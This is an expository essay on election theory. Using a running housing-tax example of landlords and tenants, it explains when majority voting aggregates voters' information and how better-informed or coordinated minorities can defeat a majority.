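Kim and Fey's voters either know the state or know nothing about it. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, looked for a condition that would cover noisy signals and a wide range of preferences. Suppose some news makes everyone more confident that rents will rise. Some residents will switch to supporting the tax and others to opposing it. Bhattacharya's condition is that, after any such change in belief, a randomly chosen voter must always be more likely to switch towards one particular option than away from it. This must hold whether voters start out nearly certain of H, nearly certain of L or somewhere in between.

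If this condition, which Bhattacharya calls *preference monotonicity*, holds, a large electorate decides as if everyone knew the state, under any voting rule. It holds automatically when everyone responds to news in the same direction, as in a jury where new evidence of guilt never makes anyone more inclined to acquit. It can also hold in a divided community, such as one with a few landlords and many tenants, as long as more tenants than landlords are about to change their minds at every level of confidence.

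Counting the members of each group is therefore not enough. Tenants may outnumber landlords three to one and still have fewer members close to changing their minds at a particular level of confidence. Good news for the landlords then increases support for the tax at some levels of confidence and reduces it at others.

Suppose signals are right 60 percent of the time. At some shared belief about rents, ten landlords and ten tenants out of every hundred residents are undecided enough to follow their signals. Another 30 residents accept the tax regardless, and the remaining 50 reject it. Six of the undecided landlords and four of the undecided tenants accept in H, while four of the landlords and six of the tenants accept in L. Support is 40 percent in both states, so the tax fails in both, even if most residents would want it in one of them.

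This can be an equilibrium because of what residents learn from imagining a tie. When support is the same in H and L, a tie is equally likely in both states, so it doesn't change residents' beliefs, and the same people keep following their signals. If the belief that balances the two groups differs from residents' initial belief, support has to be slightly higher in one state than in the other. In a large electorate, even a tiny difference makes a tie much more likely in one state, which moves beliefs to the required point.

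Bhattacharya's *Supplement to "Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections"* (2013) proves that such a balance exists for some signals whenever the condition fails. The proof compares a belief at which news raises net support for the tax with another at which news lowers it. Weak enough signals move each voter's belief only a little, so their effect on total support is positive at the first belief, negative at the second, and zero somewhere between. Almost any voting rule then has an equilibrium near that point in which the same option wins in both states.

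Some equilibria can be even worse. If news moves votes in the wrong direction on balance, some voting rules pass the tax only in the state where it ought to fail. The vote count then responds to the evidence because minority voters change their votes.

### Three equilibria in one community

*Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2021) applies this idea to voters with different left-right positions. Each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their own position, but nobody is sure where the policies lie. The paper's 2023 revision simplifies this to a choice between a familiar status quo and a reform with uncertain effects. If everyone knows that the reform will be to the left of the status quo, every equilibrium aggregates information, even though voters are unsure how far left it will be. If the reform might be on either side, left-wing and right-wing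 voters have opposed preferences, and three kinds of equilibrium are possible.

One example in the 2021 paper can be adapted to the housing tax. The line now runs from the landlords with the most at stake to the tenants with the most at stake. Tenants make up 75 percent of the community and landlords 25 percent, and signals are right 80 percent of the time. Even the tenant with the most to gain would lose three times as much from higher rents as she would gain from lower ones, so she supports the tax only if she is at least 75 percent sure that rents will fall. Other tenants need to be even surer. Landlords are equally cautious, but they want the tax to raise rents.

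Under simple majority rule, Bhattacharya's method gives the following expected support for the tax in a very large electorate.

| Equilibrium | Who follows their signals | Support in L | Support in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | Many tenants | 64% | 36% |
| Activist voting | Landlords and tenants with the most at stake | 12% | 12% |
| Block voting | Almost nobody | 25% | 25% |

Only the informed-choice equilibrium gives the tenants what they want in both states. In this equilibrium, voters who imagine a tie consider L about 94 percent likely. At that belief, about 27 percent of residents are tenants who accept the tax whatever their signal, and another 45 percent are tenants who accept it only if their signal favours L. Everyone else rejects it. The tax wins in L by the same margin as it loses in H, so a tie is about equally likely in both states. As in the earlier case, a very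 small departure from this balance is enough to keep beliefs at 94 percent.

In the *activist voting* equilibrium, most residents are too unsure about rents to risk the tax. Only the landlords and tenants with the strongest interests might accept it (each group is about 12 percent of the community). The two groups accept on opposite signals, so a change of state adds as many supporters from one group as it removes from the other. The count therefore provides almost no evidence about rents, and the more cautious residents remain as unsure as before.

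The *block voting* equilibrium has a different cause. Almost all landlords accept and all tenants reject, whatever their signals, because nearly everyone else is also ignoring theirs. With support close to 25 percent, a tie is very unlikely, but it is less unlikely in H than in L because the few landlords who respond to their signals are more likely to accept in H. Residents who vote as if there were a tie therefore vote as if rents were going to rise, in which case landlords want the tax and tenants do not.

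Better evidence does not remove the two bad equilibria. If the signals in this example were right 99 percent of the time, almost any resident could work out what the tax would do to rents, but activist voting would still leave support at just under 25 percent in both states. The tenants would fail to pass a tax that three-quarters of the community wanted. Bhattacharya finds that the problem persists whatever the relative sizes of the two groups, as long as the voting rule would make the reform pass in one state and fail in the other if everybody knew the truth. This is more pessimistic than Kim and Fey's result, in which enough informed voters always removed the failure. The results differ partly because Kim and Fey's informed voters are completely certain, so they have no reason to think about what a tie would imply.

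### Expectations as well as evidence

In what economists call a coordination problem, people could all do well under one arrangement but may get stuck in another because each is responding to the rest. Bhattacharya regards elections with opposed groups as coordination problems. The tenants have enough evidence to decide correctly and enough votes to win, but whether they succeed depends on how they expect others to vote.

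Suppose every tenant began to follow her signal while the landlords continued to accept. Support would be 85 percent in L and 40 percent in H, so the tax would pass only when it lowered rents. All the tenants would gain, without new information or the landlords' cooperation. But a tenant who makes this change alone is unlikely to affect the result, and if she considers the case in which she would, she concludes that she should reject. Tenants could achieve the better result through block voting, if they were able to plan their votes together, although the landlords might also coordinate.

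Sometimes no equilibrium aggregates the residents' information, however well they understand one another's intentions. Suppose the tax needed only a fifth of the votes. If everyone knew the state, it would pass in both, with the landlords' 25 percent in H and the tenants' 75 percent in L. In Bhattacharya's model, no equilibrium produces this result.

A large electorate can make the wrong decision even if voters don't think about hypothetical ties. Bhattacharya considers what would happen if everyone voted sincerely, using only their initial opinion and their own signal. In the example, a large electorate would then decide correctly under majority rule only if residents initially put the probability of L between about 76 and 96 percent. If they thought the two states were equally likely, caution and opposed interests would be enough to defeat the tax in both states, with only 22 percent supporting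 it in L.

Bhattacharya suggests that this could help explain why referendums so often favour the status quo. Australian voters had approved only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments at the time of writing, and American voters had approved about 41 percent of statewide ballot initiatives since 1904. These figures are weak evidence for the theory, because voters may have had good reasons to think many of the proposals were bad, and we don't know how many a fully informed majority would have passed.

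His evidence about coalitions is harder to reconcile with the model. He compares activist voting to the referendums on the Maastricht Treaty in the 1990s, in which the far left and the far right both opposed the treaty. In his model, however, the activists are the reform's only supporters. In the 2023 revision, he acknowledges that the model cannot explain why opposition to European integration has grown at both ends of the political spectrum.

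The theory does not predict which of the three equilibria an electorate will reach, and Bhattacharya could find no simple way to rule any of them out. He notes that the two bad ones may be easier to settle on in one respect, because in each of them people vote essentially the same way whether the tax needs 40, 50 or 60 percent of the votes. In the informed-choice equilibrium, the tenants who follow their signals must be those whose votes can decide whether the tax reaches the threshold, so if the threshold changes, different tenants have to start following theirs.

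## How much better informed must a minority be to beat the majority?

Kim and Fey assumed that every voter was equally likely to learn the state, so informed tenants outnumbered informed landlords. But in many disputes the smaller group knows more. A landlord who lets ten flats has about ten times as much at stake in rents as any one of her tenants, and she may follow the market for a living. If landlords are sufficiently better informed than tenants, they can win in both states, even though everyone votes on their own evidence.

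### Why the smaller group may know more

Studying a tax takes time, and a resident who studies it gains only if her vote decides the result. The benefit of better evidence is therefore roughly the chance that her vote is decisive multiplied by what she stands to gain or lose. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that in a large electorate this benefit is too small to justify the time. Voters would stay ignorant, and elections would not reflect what people would want if they knew more.

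Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, agreed with Downs about individual voters but not about elections. In his model, a voter can buy a signal that is right with probability ½ + x, and a larger x costs more. As the electorate grows, each voter buys less information, so the result depends on the cost of very small amounts. In an example where the right decision is worth one unit to each voter and the signal costs x², the right option wins about 74 percent of the time in a very large electorate. If the cost is x³, so that a little information is almost free, the probability approaches one. If even the first bit of information has a noticeable cost, voters buy none and the right option wins half the time.

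Martinelli's voters share a common interest, apart from some partisans whose votes cancel out. When interests are opposed, the same reasoning implies that the side with more at stake per person has more reason to become informed. A landlord and a tenant have about the same chance of casting the deciding vote, so a landlord with ten flats has about ten times as much reason as a tenant to find out what a proposed tax would do.

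*Voter Attention and Distributive Politics* (Heese 2020) gives an extreme example. Each voter can either buy certain knowledge of the state at a fixed price or learn nothing. The majority cares only slightly about the decision, and the minority cares a great deal. Suppose 70 percent of residents are tenants and 30 percent are landlords. If information is free, everybody gets it and the tenants win by 70 to 30. If it is very expensive, nobody buys it and the result does not depend on the state. At some prices in between, only landlords buy it. If the uninformed tenants then split evenly, each side gets 35 of their votes, and the landlords win by 65 to 35 in both states. Cheaper information can therefore harm the majority before it helps, if the price falls far enough to attract landlords but not tenants.

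Small groups may also find it easier to share the work of becoming informed. In *An Information Rationale for the Power of Special Interests*, Lohmann (1998) applies this to politicians seeking re-election. Everyone in a group benefits when one member monitors the government, so each would rather leave the work to somebody else, a problem that smaller groups overcome more easily. Incumbents then improve their chances by favouring the groups that can monitor them better, even where the majority loses more than the minority gains. In an earlier version of the argument, *Electoral Incentives, Informational Asymmetries, and the Policy Bias Toward Special Interests*, Lohmann (1994) argues that better-than-average incumbents are more likely to survive this scrutiny, which partly makes up for the harm.

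*Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2017) likewise finds that selective attention gives more power to small groups and to voters with extreme preferences. In both theories, the minority gains influence because politicians cater to people who are paying attention. A direct vote on a tax involves no such politician, so the landlords' knowledge can affect the result only through their votes.

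### Comparing share times signal gap

Suppose signals are unbiased, meaning they are right equally often in both states, and everyone votes informatively, so a tenant with signal l accepts the tax and a landlord with signal l rejects it. A signal with gap Δ is then right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. For example, a signal that is right 60 percent of the time has a gap of 0.2, and one that is right 80 percent of the time has a gap of 0.6.

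Tenants vote for the option that really suits tenants whenever their signals are right. Landlords vote for it only when their signals are wrong. Adding up the two groups, the expected share of the vote for the tenants' option is

½ + ½ × (tenants' share × tenants' gap − landlords' share × landlords' gap).

In a large electorate, the majority therefore wins in both states only if its share times its signal gap exceeds the minority's share times the minority's gap. This condition is a calculation from the standard model, not a published theorem. It drops Deng and colleagues' assumption that everyone has equally good signals. Heese makes an equivalent comparison to explain why better-informed groups win.

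Suppose 70 percent of a community are tenants, whose signals are right 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent are landlords, whose signals are right 80 percent of the time. The tenants' product is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the landlords' is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Of every 100 residents, 42 tenants and 6 landlords are expected to vote for the option that suits the tenants, so it loses with 48 percent of the vote in either state. If the landlords' signals were right only 60 percent of the time, like the tenants', 12 landlords would vote for that option by mistake, and it would win with 54 percent.

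Of the 70 tenants, 42 vote correctly and 28 incorrectly, so most of their votes cancel out, leaving a margin of 14. The 30 landlords split 24 to 6, a margin of 18 for their side. A group's weight in the result is its margin, so a large group with poor evidence can have very little weight.

The same formula shows how accurate the minority must be. The table gives the accuracy above which the minority's option wins in both states.

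| Majority share | Majority right 55% of the time | Majority right 60% | Majority right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| 60% | 58% | 65% | 80% |
| 70% | 62% | 73% | 97% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | Impossible |
| 90% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

A minority with only slightly better evidence can beat a narrow majority. A majority of 70 percent can withstand even perfectly informed opponents if its signals are right more than about 71 percent of the time. Small improvements in the majority's evidence also have a large effect, because they apply to so many people. In the worked example, the tenants would be evenly matched with the minority if their accuracy rose from 60 to just under 63 percent.

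Even when signals are biased, the difference between the two products is the amount by which support for the tax is higher in L, where the tenants want it, than in H. If that difference is positive but the signals lean towards one state, some tenants may have to vote against their signals, as in Han and colleagues' example of the COVID-19 policy. If the difference is negative, voting against their signals can't help the tenants.

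### Why a larger electorate can make matters worse

When a hostile minority is sufficiently better informed, adding voters in the same proportions makes the majority more likely to lose, even if its members are right more often than not. Condorcet's theorem suggests that adding voters should protect such a majority. But here the expected vote for the tenants' option stays at 48 percent, and with more voters, chance is less likely to lift it above half.

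With 100 residents, the tenants' option is expected to fall two votes short of half, and chance typically moves the count by between four and five votes. With 10,000 residents, it is expected to fall 200 votes short, and chance typically moves the count by only about 46. The table shows how likely the tenants are to get the decision that suits them in this case and in two others.

| Residents | 30% are landlords, right 80% of the time | 30% are landlords, right 60% of the time | Exactly 30 landlords, always right |
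|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 79% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 9% | More than 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the last column, the landlords are as well informed as anyone could be, but their number stays at 30 while the number of tenants grows. Every 100 extra tenants add 20 net votes to the tenants' side, so the two sides are level at 180 residents, and the tenants are almost sure to win once there are about 500 or more. A majority wins by numbers alone if the minority's share of the electorate shrinks towards zero, but not if that share stays fixed. A town that doubles in size usually gains landlords as well as tenants, so the first column is often more realistic.

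These figures depend on the landlords' signals being independent. If all the landlords relied on one market report that was right 80 percent of the time, they would all be wrong whenever the report was, and the tenants' option would then get 72 percent of the vote. The tenants would win about 20 percent of the time however large the town became, so a shared source limits how reliably a well-informed minority can win.

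The last column also assumes that tenants remain right 60 percent of the time as the town grows. Martinelli's model gives a reason to doubt this, because each voter in it learns less when there are more voters. The next table uses his example in which information costs x³. The first two rows start from his figures, and the third extends the same calculation.

| Voters with a common interest | Each is right | Expected lead of the right option | Probability of a wrong decision |
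|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58.2% | 17 votes | 4.7% |
| 1,001 | 53.2% | 65 votes | 2.0% |
| 10,001 | 51.2% | 241 votes | 0.8% |

The group decides better as it grows, but its lead becomes a smaller share of the electorate. Suppose these voters were tenants, and landlords who always knew the state joined the vote. It would take 17 landlords to cancel the lead of 101 tenants, about 17 percent of the tenants' number, and 241 to cancel the lead of 10,001, about 2.4 percent. When learning takes effort, a large majority can therefore be easier to beat, relative to its size, than a small one. The calculation overstates the danger somewhat, because tenants who saw that the landlords had made the race close would have more reason to learn.

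### What the majority gains by voting as a block

Tenants who know they are at this disadvantage can do better by ignoring their signals. In the worked example, 70 percent of voters are tenants and 30 percent are landlords. Landlords who follow their signals make support for the tax 18 points higher in H than in L. Tenants can offset at most 14 of those points, which they do by all following their own signals. Whatever tenants do, support will be at least four points higher in H, where they want the tax to fail, than in L, where they want it to pass. So no tenant voting plan can make a large electorate reach the decision they want in both states.

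The tenants can at best secure the right decision in one of the two states. If they all vote to reject, the tax fails with at least 70 percent against it, which suits them in H and harms them in L. If the two states are equally likely, they get the right decision half the time. If they instead follow their signals, they get it 33 percent of the time in a town of 100 and almost never in a town of 10,000. If H has a probability of 0.7, voting to reject gives them the right decision 70 percent of the time. When both mistakes are equally bad, they should all vote for the option that suits the more likely state.

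In Bhattacharya's model, block voting kept tenants from deciding correctly even though they had enough evidence to do so. Here, block voting is the tenants' best reply to better-informed opponents, but it means the outcome no longer depends on anyone's evidence, including the tenants' own.

If landlords keep following their signals, the tenants do not need a complete block, because support in H would fall below one half if just over 7 percent of tenants rejected the tax regardless. But a complete block also works against landlords who adapt their votes to the tenants' plan, since 70 percent of the votes prevail whatever the other 30 percent do.

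A single tenant has no reason to start such a block. Suppose the states are equally likely and both mistakes are equally bad. If everyone follows their signals, the tax's expected vote share is 48 percent in L and 52 percent in H, so a tie gives a tenant no information about rents and her best choice is to follow her own signal. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow their signals, although the tenants then get the wrong decision nearly every time in a large town. It is not a strong equilibrium, because the tenants would all gain by changing their votes together.

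### When voters choose how much to learn

The calculation so far treats the accuracy of each group's signals as fixed. In *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests*, Heese (2022) lets voters choose how accurate their signals are and calls the result an informational contest. In one example, each of 31 voters has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the majority. The table shows how often the majority gets its way for different ratios of a minority voter's stake to a majority voter's.

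| Minority voter's relative stake | Cost rises with the square of x | Cost rises with the cube of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 94% |
| 1 | 65% | 86% |
| 2 | 50% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 75% |
| 4 | 21% | 75% |

When the cost rises with the square of x, a voter's signal gap is proportional to her stake. The minority is half the size of the majority, so the two sides are evenly matched when each minority voter has twice as much at stake as each majority voter. When the cost rises with the cube, the gap grows more slowly than the stake, and a voter with four times the stake would want a gap only twice as large. Minority voters are also already certain of the state by the time they have three times as much at stake, so raising their stakes further cannot make them better informed.

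The first column implies that if a tax only moves money between the two groups, and signal gaps are proportional to stakes, neither group has an advantage. Suppose 70 tenants each rent one flat, and 30 landlords own the 70 flats between them. A change in rents affects the average landlord 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much as a tenant. The landlords' signal gap is larger by the same factor, which exactly offsets their smaller numbers.

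In very large electorates, Heese finds that the minority needs more than this. He proves that if slight attention has a low enough cost, meaning that the cost rises faster than the cube of x, there is an equilibrium in which the group with more information in total wins in both states. Almost nobody learns anything, and the few who do are nearly undecided. The uninformed votes have to split almost evenly between the two options, because if they leaned clearly to one side, the race would not be close and nobody would have a reason to learn.

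A higher stake increases a group's total information because each member who learns will learn more, and a wider range of members will find it worthwhile to learn at all. If the cost rises as x to the power d, these effects together make a group's weight grow as its stake per person to the power 2/(d − 1), which is two-thirds for d = 4. Thirty landlords facing 70 tenants would then need about 3.6 times as much at stake per person, assuming that the same fraction of each group is nearly undecided. For d = 5 they would need about 5.4 times as much. A simple transfer from tenants to landlords would give the landlords only 2.3 times as much at stake per person, so the tenants would stay in control. As information becomes cheaper still, stakes matter less relative to numbers.

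Landlords can also gain an advantage without having higher stakes. Heese shows that a group will win this contest if its members can learn easily enough. Insiders on a committee might be such a group. Disagreement within a group can put it at a disadvantage. If tenants start out with widely different opinions about rents, fewer of them are near the point where a little evidence would change their vote, so fewer bother to look for any.

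If the landlords have more information in total, no equilibrium of Heese's model gives the tenants the right decision in both states when the electorate is large. There are other equilibria, including one in which voters learn so little that the option favoured at the outset wins in both states. The tenants would get the same result by voting as a block for that option.

Ignorance of this kind can persist even without a hostile minority. In *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese revisits the 2006 version of Martinelli's model and finds that it has a second, inefficient equilibrium unless voters are exactly indifferent between the options beforehand. If few people are learning, voters expect the initial favourite to win comfortably, so others have little reason to learn. If more people began to follow the evidence, the race could become closer, which would give others more reason to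 do the same. Campaigns to inform voters have often had little effect, and Heese suggests this may be because they give people facts without changing what they expect their neighbours to know.

Whether a minority victory is bad depends partly on why the minority knows more. It is always a failure if the standard is the decision an informed majority would make. But if landlords win because each of them has far more at stake, they may gain more than the tenants lose, and Heese regards this as a way for a simple majority vote to take account of how much people care. Lohmann, and Matějka and Tabellini, are less favourable to the influence of attentive groups. In Lohmann's account, special interests can win even when they gain less than the majority loses, and Matějka and Tabellini find that public goods receive too little funding. Heese's defence is also weak when landlords know more only because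 they can get information more easily. An association that sends its members a rent survey can change the result of the vote without changing how much anyone stands to gain or lose.

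## How large must a majority be to withstand a minority that plans its votes together?

When everyone votes on their own evidence, landlords can beat a larger group of tenants only by being better informed. If the landlords can plan their votes together, they can instead ignore their evidence and all vote the same way. Deng and colleagues worked out how large a majority must be to withstand any such plan. In one of their examples, it must exceed five-sixths of the voters, even though the minority knows no more than anyone else.

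In their model everybody votes, there are no partisans, and landlords and tenants receive equally good signals. Any group of residents, however large, can agree on a voting plan before the signals arrive.

### What a minority gains by voting as a block

In the example, signal h appears with probability 0.75 in state H, where the tax raises rents, and 0.5 in state L, where it lowers them. Suppose 70 of every 100 residents are tenants, and their plan leads 60 percent of them to vote for the option that suits tenants in either state. (The paper makes landlords the majority, but the mathematics is the same.) If the landlords use the same plan in reverse, 60 percent of them vote against that option. It then gets 42 votes from tenants and 12 from landlords, and wins 54 to 46 in both states.

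Suppose instead that all 30 landlords vote to accept the tax. In H, 28 tenants also accept it by mistake, so the tax passes by 58 to 42 and rents rise. In L, the tax passes by 72 to 28, which is what the tenants want. The landlords would have lost in L anyway, so voting this way gets them the decision they want in H without making them worse off in L.

They did this without using any evidence about rents. The block vote is also not a misreport, because it can succeed without anyone drawing a false conclusion from it. It would work even if the tenants knew all about it, as long as they had no time to change their own plan.

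### The majority's most robust plan

Tenants who do not know how the landlords will vote need a plan that produces many correct votes in both states. Deng and colleagues therefore look for the plan that maximises whichever is smaller, the share of tenants who reject the tax in H or the share who accept it in L.

The tenants would do badly if they followed their signals. In H, 75 percent of them would reject the tax, but in L only 50 percent would accept it. Even if tenants made up 95 percent of the community, their votes for the tax in L would be only 47.5 percent of the total, so the landlords could defeat it by all voting against it.

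The tenants can correct this by moving some votes from rejection to acceptance. Suppose a tenant with signal l always accepts, and a tenant with signal h rejects with probability r. The share of tenants who vote correctly is then

- 0.75r in H, where the correct votes come from tenants who receive h and reject;
- 1 − 0.5r in L, where the only mistakes come from tenants who receive h and reject.

Raising r increases the share of tenants who vote correctly in H and reduces it in L, so the smaller of the two shares is largest when they are equal. This happens at r = 0.8, where 60 percent of tenants vote correctly in each state. An association could get the same result by asking one tenant in five to accept the tax whatever their signal and the rest to follow their signals.

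The proof that no other plan does better has two parts. First, the best plan must give the same correct share in both states, because otherwise the tenants could raise the lower share by adjusting their response to one of the signals. This fixes how strongly they should respond to one signal relative to the other. In the example, the response to h must differ from a coin toss by 0.6 times as much as the response to l. Second, the correct share rises above one half in proportion to these differences, so they should be as large as possible. The response to l can differ by at most 50 percentage points, which makes acceptance certain. The response to h then differs by 30 points, which gives the 80 percent.

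Tenants could follow a more hesitant plan, accepting two-thirds of the time after l and rejecting five-eighths of the time after h. About 55 percent would then vote correctly in H and 52 percent in L. With no opponents, a large community of tenants would still decide correctly, but it would take far fewer hostile votes to change the result.

Write M for the share of correct votes that the best plan guarantees, p for the probability of h in state H, and q for its probability in state L. When h is the more common signal on average (p + q is more than one), tenants with h should reject with probability 1/(p + q), and

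M = p / (p + q).

When l is at least as common, the roles of the signals are reversed, and

M = (1 − q) / [(1 − q) + (1 − p)].

The example gives M = 0.75/1.25 = 3/5. In the earlier COVID-19 example, voters with a "high risk" signal supported the policy five times in seven. That was already the voters' most robust plan, since 1/(0.8 + 0.6) = 5/7.

### The threshold

If a fraction α of the voters are tenants, their most robust plan gives the right option at least αM of the vote in a large electorate, even if every landlord votes against it. The tenants are therefore safe when αM is more than one half, or

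α > 1 / (2M).

With M = 3/5, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 percent. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold as ½ + q/(2p) when h is the more common signal. The majority needs the surplus over one half, q/(2p), because h also appears in the wrong state, and the surplus grows with the frequency of those errors.

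| Probability of h in H | Probability of h in L | Signal gap | Guaranteed share M | Majority must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 73% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 57% | 87.5% |

The signals from the original housing example, in the third row, require a majority of 72 percent. As signals get worse, the threshold approaches 100 percent. If the signals are right only 51 percent of the time in each state, a block of 2 percent of the voters can upset the majority's plan.

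Bias makes things worse for a given signal gap. Signals with a gap of 0.25 that were equally accurate in both states would require a majority of 80 percent instead of 83. The difference arises because majority voting has a fixed pass mark of one half. To get their votes onto the right side of it in both states, some tenants must vote without regard to their signals, which wastes part of the group's evidence. (Deng and colleagues propose another procedure that avoids this loss.)

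The threshold applies to votes cast, so turnout matters. Suppose 90 of 100 residents are tenants and the other ten are landlords. If only half the tenants vote but all the landlords do, tenants cast 45 of the 55 votes, or 82 percent, just below the threshold in the main example.

### Why stable outcomes exist only above the threshold

Deng and colleagues prove that a strong equilibrium, in the approximate sense suited to large electorates, exists only when the majority exceeds 1/(2M). They also prove that every such equilibrium gives the majority the decision it would want if it knew the state.

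If the tenants' majority is above the threshold and they use their most robust plan, the landlords cannot change the result in either state. The tenants then have almost nothing to gain by changing their plan.

A deal between some tenants and some landlords might still benefit both, because people who disagree in every state can agree about which risks to avoid. In the paper's example, adapted to the tax, two landlords and one tenant consider the two states equally likely. A landlord gains one unit if the tax passes in H and five if it fails in L. The tenant gains five units if it fails in H and one if it passes in L. Each side therefore cares most about avoiding a change in rents that would hurt it.

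If all three accept after h and reject after l, the tax passes 84 percent of the time in H and 50 percent in L. If they instead agree to ignore their signals and each accept with probability one-third, the tax passes 26 percent of the time in either state. A landlord's expected benefit rises by about 0.3 units and the tenant's by about 1.3.

Such deals are impossible once the tenants get their way almost all the time in both states. A change that noticeably helped the landlords would have to hurt the tenants in one state, and the tenants could gain almost nothing in the other to make up for it.

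No strong equilibrium is bad, because whatever the landlords do, even a bare majority of tenants has a reply that wins in both states. Some tenants, equal in number to the landlords, cancel the landlords' votes by reversing their voting pattern after each signal. If 80 percent of landlords with signal h accept, 80 percent of these tenants reject when they receive h. Because both groups receive h equally often, their combined votes split evenly in each state. The remaining tenants use the robust plan and decide the result.

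With 70 tenants and 30 landlords, 30 tenants cancel out the landlords' votes and the other 40 cast 24 correct votes, so the right option gets 54 votes per 100 in each state. If a plan gives the tenants the wrong decision with non-negligible probability, they can gain by switching to this reply, so that plan is not a strong equilibrium.

**No strong equilibrium exists below the threshold.** A strong equilibrium would have to give the tenants the right decision in both states, but below the threshold no tenant plan supplies more than half of all votes for the right option in both. In at least one state, the landlords can therefore win by all voting for the option they want there. Because they gain by doing this, the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

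Together, the last two arguments produce an endless cycle. The table follows it for 70 tenants and 30 landlords with M = 3/5.

| Tenants' plan | Landlords | Support for the tax in H | Support in L | Landlords win in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use the robust plan | All accept | 58 | 72 | H |
| 30 always reject, 40 use the robust plan | All accept | 46 | 54 | Neither |
| 30 always reject, 40 use the robust plan | All reject | 16 | 24 | L |
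| 30 always accept, 40 use the robust plan | All reject | 46 | 54 | Neither |
| 30 always accept, 40 use the robust plan | All accept | 76 | 84 | H |

In this cycle, whichever side changes its plan last gets what it wants. The tenants can win in both states if they know how the landlords will vote, and the landlords can win in one of them if they know the tenants' plan. The theorem does not predict who will win when the vote is held.

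A group's temptation to change plans does not fade as the electorate grows, unlike the lone landlord's temptation to abandon her signal, which became negligible in a large community. Let one unit be the smallest amount a resident can have at stake. Below the threshold, some group in a large electorate can always gain roughly a quarter of a unit times the probability of the less likely state. If the states are equally likely, that is about an eighth of a unit.

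### How many voters the guarantee needs

All these shares are averages, so chance can still upset a majority that is only slightly above the threshold. Deng and colleagues prove that, with n voters, the most robust plan fails with probability at most

2 × exp(−2c²αn), where c = (αM − ½)/3.

Suppose tenants make up 90 percent of the voters and M is 3/5. The right option's expected share of the vote is then at least 54 percent, and c is 0.04/3, or about 0.013. With 10,000 voters, the exponent is −3.2 and the bound on the probability of failure is about 8 percent. The next table compares the bound with a direct calculation that assumes every landlord votes for the wrong option.

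| Voters | Success guaranteed by the bound | Success by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No guarantee | About 80% |
| 1,000 | No guarantee | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 20,000 | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

The bound is very cautious, partly because the proof uses only a third of the available margin. In practice, a town of 1,000 would be large enough. Below the threshold, a larger electorate makes the landlords more certain to win in whichever state they target. For example, if tenants make up 80 percent of the voters, the robust plan yields only 48 correct votes per 100.

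### If the minority knows the state

Deng and colleagues assume that both groups receive equally good signals. Their model doesn't cover a minority of landlords who know exactly what the tax will do, but we can deduce from the proof what would happen.

The guarantee above the threshold still holds when the landlords plan their votes together, because it already counts every landlord's vote against the tenants in both states, which is the most that perfectly informed landlords could achieve. The tenants in the main example are therefore still safe if they make up more than five-sixths of the voters. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) uses a similar worst-case approach to combine reports from truthful experts and hostile ones who may report anything. There too, the rules are provably optimal only if the hostile share is below a certain limit.

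The cancelling argument fails because it holds only when both groups have the same signals. Informed landlords all accept in H and all reject in L. To cancel their votes, 30 tenants would have to reject in H and accept in L, which they could do only if they also knew the state.

Even all 70 tenants together can make support for the tax at most 17.5 points higher in L than in H (70 times the signal gap of 0.25), while the landlords make it 30 points higher in H. The tenants can therefore win in at most one state, as in the earlier case where the better-informed landlords followed their signals.

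| Tenants' plan | Votes for the tenants' option in H | Votes for it in L | Tenants win in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust plan | 42 | 42 | Neither |
| Follow signals | 52.5 | 35 | H |
| All reject | 70 | 0 | H |
| All accept | 0 | 70 | L |

The plan that was best for a majority above the threshold is now the worst of the four. It splits the tenants' strength evenly between the two states, so they have too few votes to get the decision they want in either. They do better to secure that decision in one state and give up the other, as the landlords did when they were at a disadvantage.

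This also changes which voting plans are stable. Suppose H is at least as likely as L, and every resident has the same amount at stake in each state. If all the tenants reject the tax, the landlords cannot change the outcome, and the tenants cannot do better by voting differently against landlords who vote according to the state. One side's gain is the other's loss, so no deal between them can help both. The block vote is therefore a strong equilibrium, although it rejects the tax in both states, which is the wrong decision for the majority in L. A 70 percent majority thus has a stable plan against perfectly informed landlords, whereas it had none when the groups were equally informed.

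Landlords can do this without perfect knowledge. If signals are equally accurate in both states, the tenants have no winning reply once the landlords' share times their signal gap exceeds the same product for the tenants. Landlords also start to win at this threshold when everyone votes informatively.

### Is unlimited coordination too demanding a test?

A strong equilibrium must withstand plans by groups of any size, and many theorists consider this requirement unreasonable. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, point out that the groups that upset an outcome in Deng and colleagues' model typically contain all the voters of one type. They think so many people are unlikely to work together in a large election. If the minority can organise only in smaller groups, even a bare majority may have a stable plan that gives it the right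 decision.

Another objection, from Moreno and Wooders (1996), is that strong equilibrium is too strict because it gives weight to plans that some of their own members would abandon. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider people who can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. Their agreements must be self-enforcing, so a group's plan should count as a threat only if no smaller group within it would want to break away.

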